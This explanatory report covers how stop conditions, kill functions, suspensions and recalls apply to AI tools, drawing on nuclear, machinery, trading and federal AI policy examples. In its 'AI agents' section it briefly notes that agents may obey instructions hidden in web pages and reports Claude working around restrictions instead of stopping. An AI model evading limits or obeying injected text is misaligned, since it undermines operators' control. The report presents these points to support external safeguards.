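- A safety limit applies to a process variable, such as pressure, that must stay within bounds to protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, and may restart it only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees.
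- A limiting safety system setting is the point at which an automatic device acts. The operator must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.
- A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

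Limiting conditions for operation can require a shutdown even while the reactor is running normally, which makes them particularly relevant to AI tools. Suppose a standby cooling pump fails. The reactor doesn't need the pump for normal operation, but the safety analysis assumed it would be available in an accident. The specifications typically give the operator a fixed time, such as 72 hours, to repair the pump, and require a shutdown if it isn't repaired by then.

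Use C of the bridge tool relies on two engineers who work separately. If one is ill, the tool is just as accurate, but an important safeguard is missing. The authority could write a limiting condition that stops use C whenever fewer than two engineers are available and permits one remedy, such as borrowing an engineer from a neighbouring authority within 24 hours.

According to eCFR, the specifications must also include regular tests, calibrations and inspections to confirm that the plant meets its limits. Applicants must summarise the reasons for all but the administrative specifications. Giving reasons is worth copying, because a manager who finds a limit of "5% blurred" in a manual without a reason may well raise it to 10% in a busy month.

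### Stop categories and the stop button

A machine can stop in more than one way, and the fastest is sometimes the most dangerous. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, describes three categories from IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical safety of machines:

| Category | What happens to a robot arm | A rough equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is off at once, and the arm may leave its path as each joint brakes | Killing the program in the middle of a task |
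| 1 | The arm stops under control along its path, then loses power | Finishing the current photograph, saving the results and shutting down |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and keeps its power, while the control system monitors that it stays still | Pausing the program, ready to resume |

Sensor maker wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* states that categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for emergency stops, while category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the risk assessment determines which stops a machine needs.

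The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Where machines work together, it must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Emergency stops can back up other safeguards but can't replace them. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk.

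Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the people who oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Like the other requirements in the list, this applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

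This provision lets people stop a system, but it doesn't specify what to measure, what threshold should trigger a stop or who can authorise a restart. The developer and deployer have to decide these, along with what a stop covers. If an engineer stops the bridge tool on Friday, it will produce no new readings, but Thursday's readings may already be in the repair schedule. The stop procedure should also put those readings on hold until somebody has checked them.

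### Automated driving

Stopping a car on a motorway is not always safe. SAE International's standard J3016, which supplies the usual vocabulary for automated driving, defines two terms for handling this. The operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was built for. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. When the car is about to leave its domain, an SAE Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

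UN Regulation No. 157 sets out the timing for systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, at up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It then slows down in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during those 10 seconds and another 160 or so while braking. The system therefore has to keep driving properly for some 19 seconds and half a kilometre after it has found a reason to stop. (The handover matters legally as well, because some laws give drivers immunity while the system is driving.)

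The system can do this only if it detects the problem early. If a designer sets the stop to trigger only after the cameras fail, the car will have no cameras to guide it to a stop. It's also better for the bridge tool to stop when a few photographs are blurred than when all of them are.

A safe state can also be wrong for the circumstances. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been safer, but the software had not detected that she was underneath.

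### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million. Knight and its customers accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

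The fault was in Knight's order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had installed new code on the router's servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending smaller orders because it no longer received that signal.

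In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but didn't have. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

Knight had several parts of a stop condition, but they weren't connected:

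- It measured its positions, and senior staff saw an unusual volume building up when the market opened. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind in heavy trading.
- It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. At the average rate, the account would have passed this limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block orders.
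- Its system sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.
- It had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Without that guidance, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

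Knight would have lost far less money if it had disconnected first and investigated afterwards. If the loss had grown evenly, a stop after five minutes would have cut it to about $50 million. Some people at Knight already knew how to build such a stop, since the firm automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

One missing control the SEC mentions is a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it. This would have been a particularly good check because it doesn't require anyone to predict what might go wrong. Nobody at Knight had foreseen that a function abandoned nine years earlier would run again, but millions of orders leaving for 212 entering is plainly wrong whatever the cause. The road authority could similarly count how many cracks the tool reports each week. If the number falls from 15 to 2,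 the authority should stop using the tool and investigate, even if every photograph looks sharp.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly how to block erroneous orders. An incident review should therefore look for the cause of the fault and for a stop that would have limited the harm from any similar fault.

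### Trading rules since then

Knight broke a rule that was already in force. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders beyond pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that manual controls are enough for an order handled entirely by hand, but the pre-trade controls must be automated if any electronic system helps to execute the order. A good general principle is that a process needs an automatic stop if it runs too fast for a person to stop it.

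The broker chooses its own dollar threshold but, according to the SEC's staff, should be ready to explain its choice and show how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure. A threshold of $10 billion would satisfy a rule that required only a number, but it would not have stopped Knight. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the failure, so a signature is weak evidence that a stop works, and testing is better. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes firms testing whether their limits would catch erroneous orders in different scenarios.

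The EU's requirements are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping them all. It must also be able to shut its systems down without causing disorderly trading.

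RTS 6 covers most of the six parts of a stop condition. Systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system is disabled automatically, and only a designated member of staff can enable it again. Both the trader and an independent risk function monitor the algorithm, so the decision doesn't rest solely with the person whose profits depend on it. The firm must review and test its arrangements for disruptions every year, including its policy on using the kill function.

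ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers an effective kill function essential, especially when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. But cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used a kill function after half an hour, it would still have had billions of dollars of unwanted positions to sell or buy back. Applying the limits before each order goes out matters more, but in a February briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) listed these controls among the areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged.

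### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, buying, sending messages and changing files. Like Knight's router, it can do a lot of damage before anyone looks. Unlike the router's, its steps aren't written out in advance, so it's harder to list the faults to watch for. Limits on what the agent can spend and do are useful because they don't depend on predicting its behaviour.

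Suppose the road authority has an agent order materials for small repairs, with a limit of $2,000 per purchase. An agent that needs $95,000 of concrete could place 50 orders of $1,900 without breaking the limit, so the authority also needs limits on total spending per day and per job. These totals have to include orders from every agent sharing the work and orders that suppliers haven't billed yet. Knight's position limits left out its outstanding orders, while RTS 6 requires firms to count an order as soon as they send it. A limit on the number of actions also helps, since an agent stuck in a loop may send 500 e-mails without spending anything.

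Some actions can't be undone, such as paying a stranger, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing personal data. The agent should prepare such an action and wait for a person to approve it. Under the abstention rule, if an approval costs $10 of someone's time and a wrong payment costs $5,000, the agent should pay without approval only if fewer than one in 500 of its payments would be wrong.

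Approvals lose their value if there are too many. A manager who gets 60 requests a day will soon approve them all, for the same reasons engineers confirm readings without looking. It's better to make actions reversible where possible, for example by moving files to a folder that the software empties after 30 days, and to save approvals for the few that can't be undone. The request should show the exact action, including the amount and recipient, and the approval should lapse if the agent changes either.

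### Why the stop belongs outside the model

Writing "never spend more than $2,000" in an agent's instructions is the simplest way to limit it, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. The model may misinterpret it, lose track of it in a long task, or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in a web page. It may also treat the limit as an obstacle to finishing the job. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude, in evaluations and internal use, had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

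Robot engineers separate the stop mechanism from the program it has to stop. A technical manual from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defines a limiting device as one that stops all of a robot's motion and is independent of both the control program and the application programs. The device therefore still works if those programs fail. Anthropic's usage policy has a similar requirement for equipment that could strike someone.

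For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a payment service that rejects any order above the limit. The agent shouldn't have the password that changes the limit or be able to edit the program that enforces it. To stop the agent completely, the authority can cancel its access to the payment service, e-mail and files, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. If the agent has started other agents, the authority has to cancel their access too, just as a machine's emergency stop has to stop connected equipment.

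The Machinery Regulation also requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. An agent's access could likewise expire every hour unless a monitoring program renews it. The agent would then lose access if the monitor crashed, whereas an agent that stops only when it receives a stop signal would keep running unsupervised.

An external stop can't replace good instructions or a capable model, and an agent may still do harm within its limits. The payment service can detect that an order costs $1,900, but not that it is for the wrong kind of concrete. The limits do make the worst case smaller and easier to calculate. With a daily limit of $10,000, a purchasing agent that goes wrong overnight can't spend more than that before morning.

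An abrupt stop can also leave a job half finished. Suppose an agent is moving inspection records to a new database, and deletes each batch from the old one before checking the new copy. If the authority cuts the agent's access between those two steps, some records may exist in neither database. The agent should copy, check and only then delete, so that an interruption at any point leaves at least one good copy. The authority can then use the fastest stop without worrying about the timing.

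### False alarms

People learn to ignore a stop that triggers too often. The authority's rule was to stop the tool when more than 5% of a day's photographs are blurred, which means three or more at about 40 photographs a day. If 2% are blurred at random in normal use, three or more will be blurred on about 4.6% of days, so the tool will stop about 11 times a year with nothing wrong. If a lens gets dirty once every two years, only about one stop in 24 will be genuine, and staff will probably learn to press "restart" without checking the camera.

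Counting over more photographs reduces false stops. If the software instead checks each evening whether more than 5% of the last 200 photographs are blurred, it will stop the tool by chance on less than one day a year. A lens dirty enough to blur half of the photographs will still stop the tool on the first evening. A milder fault that blurs one in ten will usually take two or three days to trigger this rule, while the daily rule would catch it on the first day about three times in four.

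Which rule is better depends on the use. In use A, a three-day delay does little harm. In use C, 11 false stops at $1,000 each in engineers' time would cost $11,000 a year. Each error there costs $200 million, so the daily rule is worth the expense if it lowers the chance of an error by even 1 in 18,000 a year. A stop can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false, as long as people still take each one seriously. The authority can encourage this by making the check before a restart short and specific, such as photographing a test card with the camera.

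Another option is to set two thresholds, as in a nuclear plant, where automatic devices act before the plant reaches a safety limit. The software could prompt someone to clean the lens at 3% blurred and stop at 5%. Someone would then fix many faults before the software had to stop.

### Stopping at the wrong moment

Stops often trigger when people most need the tool, because the same event can cause both the stop and the need. A flood weakens bridges and also brings dark skies, wet concrete and blurred photographs. The bridge tool would then stop just as the engineers have 60 bridges to inspect. The authority's plan for the safe state would fail if it assumed an ordinary day, with four engineers and two bridges to inspect.

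The person who takes over may also be unprepared. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The surprised crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Disconnecting was reasonable because the autopilot could not have kept flying safely on false speeds, but it left the crew with a rare and confusing problem and no time to prepare. People who rely on a tool every day also lose practice at working without it, so the authority should have its engineers read some photographs unaided each month.

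Some rules make an exception for cases where stopping would make things worse. At a US plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, an operator that exceeds a safety limit must take corrective action or shut down "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety", according to the eCFR. The rule for reactors has no such exception. Such an exception is risky because a manager under pressure can usually argue that stopping is dangerous. It's safer to work out the exceptions in advance and write them into the definition of the safe state.

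Restricting how the tool is used is often better than stopping it completely. During the flood, the authority could keep using the tool's "crack" readings to decide which bridges to visit first, while ignoring every "no crack" reading. If the tool misses many cracks in bad light, the ranking becomes less useful, but nobody keeps a bridge open because the tool missed a crack. The authority would set a weight limit on bridges that nobody can reach within 24 hours, with an exception for ambulances if the bridge can bear them.

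Sometimes the authority will want to override a stop, and RTS 6 offers a sensible model. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The authority could similarly release one reading for one bridge, with two signatures and an expiry time, without switching the whole tool back on.

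### Stop conditions for the bridge tool

The authority could use the following conditions, all of them illustrative:

| | A: sorting an archive | B: ordering a repair | C: keeping a bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Share of photographs left unsorted | Site visits that find sound concrete | Blurred photographs, missed cracks found by inspectors, and engineers available |
| Threshold | Over 20% in a week | 5 of the last 10 visits | Over 5% blurred in a day, one missed wide crack, or fewer than two engineers |
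| Action | Finish the batch, then pause | Withhold new readings and hold repairs not yet begun | Withhold all readings at once and recall those from the past week |
| Safe state | Photographs stay unsorted | Routine inspections continue, and engineers choose the sites | Engineers inspect within 24 hours, or a weight limit applies |
| Person informed | Archive manager, the next working day | Repair engineer, the same day | Duty engineer at once, and a deputy after 15 minutes without a reply |
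| Authority to restart | Archive manager | Head of maintenance, after finding the cause | Head of inspections, after the tool passes a test on known cracks |

Anyone who works with the tool should be able to stop it in any of the three uses, without proving that something is wrong. Restarting it needs more evidence because the person who restarts it is vouching that the cause has gone. In use C, that person should not also be responsible for keeping traffic moving. If the same condition stops the tool three times in a month, the authority has to consider taking it out of service instead of just restarting it.

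At least once a year, the authority should trigger each stop without warning the staff. It could feed in blurred photographs and record how long the software takes to stop, whether the duty engineer's phone rings, and whether anyone can find the readings that need recalling. The drill should include a day with two engineers on leave and a dozen bridges waiting, because the safe state for use C depends on having enough people to inspect them.

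## Suspending or withdrawing a tool already in use

A stop condition may take the bridge tool out of use for an afternoon while someone cleans a lens. If a fault lasts longer, or the work around the tool changes, the road authority may have to decide whether to keep using it. It can suspend the tool, so that nobody acts on its outputs until it has passed agreed tests, or withdraw it permanently. Either decision affects every user at once, so the authority needs evidence from more than one bad day and another way to do the work.

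### What to monitor

The error rate is the most direct signal, but it is slow to reveal a change. Suppose inspectors confirm 50 serious cracks on site each quarter and look up what the tool reported for each one. (All figures about the tool are illustrative.) At the 5% miss rate the developer measured, the tool would miss two or three of them. If the authority investigates whenever the tool has missed five or more, it will investigate needlessly in about 10% of quarters. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, a quarter still has a 43% chance of ending without an investigation. The developer could detect the change sooner by pooling results from 300 authorities, but the pooled figure would hide a fault in one authority's cameras.

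Drift, a change in the inputs, can reveal the same problem within days. If a new schedule sends inspectors out on winter afternoons and the share of cracks in shadow rises from 20% to 60%, the developer's miss rates of 2.5% in daylight and 15% in shadow imply an overall miss rate of 10% (0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 15%). The software can count shaded photographs in the first week, before anyone has found a missed crack. But a new camera may alter every photograph without making the tool worse, so drift is usually a reason to test the tool before suspending it.

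The override rate, the share of the tool's readings that engineers reject, is hard to interpret. It may rise because the tool has become worse or because one bad week has shaken the engineers' confidence, and it may fall because they have stopped checking. Planting photographs of known cracks helps to show which explanation is right.

An incident can justify suspension even when all the rates look normal. A 5% miss rate implies about 10 missed cracks a year, so a single miss is weak evidence that the tool has changed. Missing a wide crack in full daylight is more worrying, because the cause may affect hundreds of other photographs.

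| Signal | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cracks missed, out of 50 confirmed on site | 5 or more | 9 or more |
| Inputs | Over 30% of a month's photographs in shadow | A camera or material with no test results |
| Overrides, normally about 5% | Under 1% or over 10% | Engineers catch under half of the planted errors |
| Incidents | One wide crack missed in daylight | An injury, or two misses with the same unexplained cause |

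### Comparing the tool with the fallback

Suspending a faulty tool helps only if the fallback is better. In the earlier example, an engineer working alone misses 10% of serious cracks, and an engineer who tends to follow the tool overlooks 60% of the cracks it misses. If the tool's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the two together miss 6% of serious cracks instead of 3%, but suspending the tool would raise that to 10%. Using the tool is worse than working without it only when its miss rate exceeds 17%, so the table sets the limit at nine missed cracks out of 50.

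The authority may still be right to suspend the tool sooner. If nobody knows why the miss rate doubled, it could double again before the next results come in. Also, 50 cracks give only a rough estimate of the rate.

The manager whose project depends on the tool should not decide whether it stays in use. The authority could give its head of inspections five working days to decide, with suspension as the default if the deadline passes. Without a default, the tool keeps running for as long as the decision is delayed.

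Engineers could check a quarter's 2,500 photographs without the tool in about 83 hours, if the authority still employs enough of them. Restoring an earlier version of the software is quicker, but it helps only if the update introduced the fault. If the light in the photographs has changed, the earlier version will miss cracks too.

### The US federal rule

The US government has applied a suspension rule to hundreds of AI uses at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it as Memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, health and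 safety, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

1. Test the tool before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool.
3. Monitor performance and adverse effects.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
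6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. As with a limiting condition in a nuclear plant, a missing safeguard can be enough to stop a tool that works well. The memorandum also requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level", but it sets no error rate and lets the agency choose the fallback.

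Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies should still apply them where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

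AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists both promoting AI adoption and overseeing compliance with the risk rules among the chief AI officer's duties. If the agency judges the officer on adoption, the officer has a reason to avoid suspending or withdrawing tools.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. In early 2026, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses still lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

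In April, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a range of outcomes:

| Agency | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
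| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one use, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, while its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

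Veterans Affairs did the most visible work, on tools including aids for reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field shows only that an agency reported a safeguard, not that the safeguard works. The published results also don't show whether so few tools were stopped because most were sound or because agencies were reluctant to stop them.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classified that tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

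Agencies may have seldom used waivers because they could reclassify a tool instead. A waiver removes one or more named requirements and needs a new certification each year. Reclassifying a tool removes all seven requirements and does not need to be renewed each year, although the agency must still document its reasons and publish a summary.

### Is the tool a "principal basis"?

Agencies classed 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not" in the 2025 inventories, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings compared uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 downgrades and eight upgrades. Nine of the downgrades were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

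The Energy Department's two reclassifications look reasonable. They covered Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general-purpose products that many staff presumably use for routine work. ELITE, a Palantir tool used in immigration enforcement, is a more doubtful case. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security rated it not high-impact on the grounds that it only supplies address data and is not a principal basis for decisions. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department's appeal to human review rests on a fallacy.

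The government's personnel office took a similar approach to hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that the office generally does not consider a tool that helps evaluate applicants high-impact if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The office argued that this review gives the decision its own justification and that overly cautious agencies were missing out on better hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool's recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision and the tool can still be exempt from the safeguards.

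The objection is strong because the personnel office assumes that the review is independent. In experiments, human reviewers have often followed wrong outputs, and an agency that reclassifies its tool no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that could reveal this. The memorandum itself allows a high-impact rating whether or not a human oversees the decision.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. That test would also cover trivial uses, such as software that alphabetizes applications, but adding a separate rating of consequence would exclude most of them.

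### Later changes at Homeland Security

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing information. It also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact. But it moved a licence plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. It also downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the entries on the app's safeguards.

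The department retired four uses. One was "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Another, in use only since January, screened job applicants' résumés. The inventory alone doesn't show whether the April deadline led to either retirement.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses. In September, its inspector general called for better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

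Homeland Security's new AI directive, which took effect the same month, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Critics point out that the directive does not require independent review or public notice of waivers, or set an expiry date for them. M-25-21's reporting rules should still apply to waivers of the seven practices, but the department's own bans have less protection.

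An auditor would learn more by listing every tool that left the high-impact category and recording whether the agency retired it, reclassified it or called it a pilot. Counting only the non-compliant tools still in use would miss most of these changes. Any change without a written reason deserves a closer look, especially if it was made just before a deadline.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to act when something goes wrong. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

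Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that following them may create such a risk, it must suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, inform the authorities and the developer or distributor. The road authority therefore couldn't wait for proof that the tool had caused an accident before suspending it. But the Article sets no error rate that would require suspension and no test for a restart, so the road authority still needs its own thresholds.

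Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. If a bridge collapsed after the tool missed a crack, the two-day limit would probably apply. The first report can be incomplete. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it.

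The developer must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that repaired the bridge tool overnight without keeping the faulty version could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

One purpose of these reports is to give early warning of harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). A regulator with reports from several road authorities could recognise a common fault where each authority might see only one odd failure.

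The amended *Article 113* postpones Articles 20 and 26 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it also postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little effect on them before December 2027.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical device makers have much more experience of withdrawing faulty products. In a US recall, the manufacturer may remove the device or correct it where it is, for example with a software update. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and they must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days if it is meant to reduce a risk to health.

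The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means harm is unlikely. If a manufacturer doesn't act on a Class I danger, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it.

Manufacturers also carry out effectiveness checks to confirm that customers received the recall notice and acted on it. Software developers need these checks too, because a customer may have blocked automatic updates. The bridge tool's developer would need a list of the version each of its 300 authorities is running, and a reply from each authority.

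Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests monitoring a new tool most closely in its first year. The figures don't show how often the devices are wrong, since a manufacturer that looks harder for faults will find more to recall.

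### Evidence for a restart

M-25-21 allows an agency to resume using a tool once it complies with the memorandum. That makes sense if the problem was a missing safeguard, but a tool that stopped because of its errors needs different evidence. Before restarting the bridge tool, the authority should know that:

- the developer can reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it;
- the repaired tool works on fresh photographs, not only on those the developer used to repair it;
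- the repair has not made the tool worse in other conditions;
- someone has re-examined the readings from the period when the tool was faulty.

The authority needs a pass mark for the second of these. Suppose the miss rate had risen from 5% to 10%. The developer could test the repaired tool on 200 new serious cracks and allow at most 12 misses. A tool that still missed 10% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one restored to 5% would pass about 80% of the time. Requiring no misses would be a mistake, because even a fully repaired tool would almost never pass.

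One authority finds only about 200 serious cracks a year, so the developer would have to collect most of the cracks for the test from other customers. If the fault involved this authority's cameras, some of the test photographs must come from those cameras. After the test, the tool could run for a month while engineers also read every photograph without its help, which would take them about 28 hours. If the developer never finds the cause, the authority could restart the tool for the archive but keep it out of decisions about repairs and closures.

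### Why organisations fail to stop

Money already spent makes a tool harder to give up. If the authority paid $900,000 for the bridge tool, that money is gone whether or not the tool stays in use, so only future savings and future harm should affect the decision. If the tool saves $150,000 a year but its new errors cost $500,000, the authority should suspend it. It is an early sign of trouble when a manager defends the tool by citing what it cost, or raises a threshold just after the tool crosses it.

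Suspending a tool can be dangerous if its users have become less skilled at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the bridge engineers' own miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, the tool would have to miss about 33% of cracks (20% ÷ 60%) before suspending it reduced the number missed. Below that rate, the authority would be right to keep using the tool, even if it should have suspended it before the engineers' skills declined. If the authority records how well its engineers do in their monthly practice without the tool, it can detect a decline while there is still time to retrain them.

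The organisation may also no longer have enough staff to do the work without the tool. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An organisation with too few people to check a tool is unlikely to have enough to replace it. A warning sign is a budget that cuts staff hours by the number the tool is expected to save. Before approving such a cut, the road authority could have the engineers who would remain do a week's work without the tool and see how much they finish.

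## Dividing duties between developer, deployer and user

Staff cuts can leave an engineer formally responsible for checks that nobody has time to do. A contract can do the same between two organisations, by giving a duty to whichever side negotiated less well. Before the road authority and the developer assign a duty, they can ask whether the party taking it on has:

- the information to know when to act and what to do;
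- the ability to do it, including the skills, time and equipment;
- the authority to act without the permission of someone who might refuse.

Suppose a contract makes the duty engineer responsible for "the accuracy of all readings". The engineer can't fulfil this duty, because they can't retrain the tool, haven't seen the test results and can't postpone an update. The same engineer could be responsible for examining 24 photographs a day, given 20 minutes for each and the power to order an inspection.

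Sometimes no single party has both the knowledge and the means to carry out a duty. The developer knows how much blur the tool can tolerate, but only the authority can send someone back to the bridge with a camera. They can split the duty, so that the developer's software rejects blurred photographs and the authority retakes them.

### A table of duties

Part of the table for the bridge tool might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

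| Duty | Holder | What the holder needs | Who acts if the holder can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the miss rate in each condition | Developer's head of testing | Photographs of cracks confirmed on site | Developer's chief engineer |
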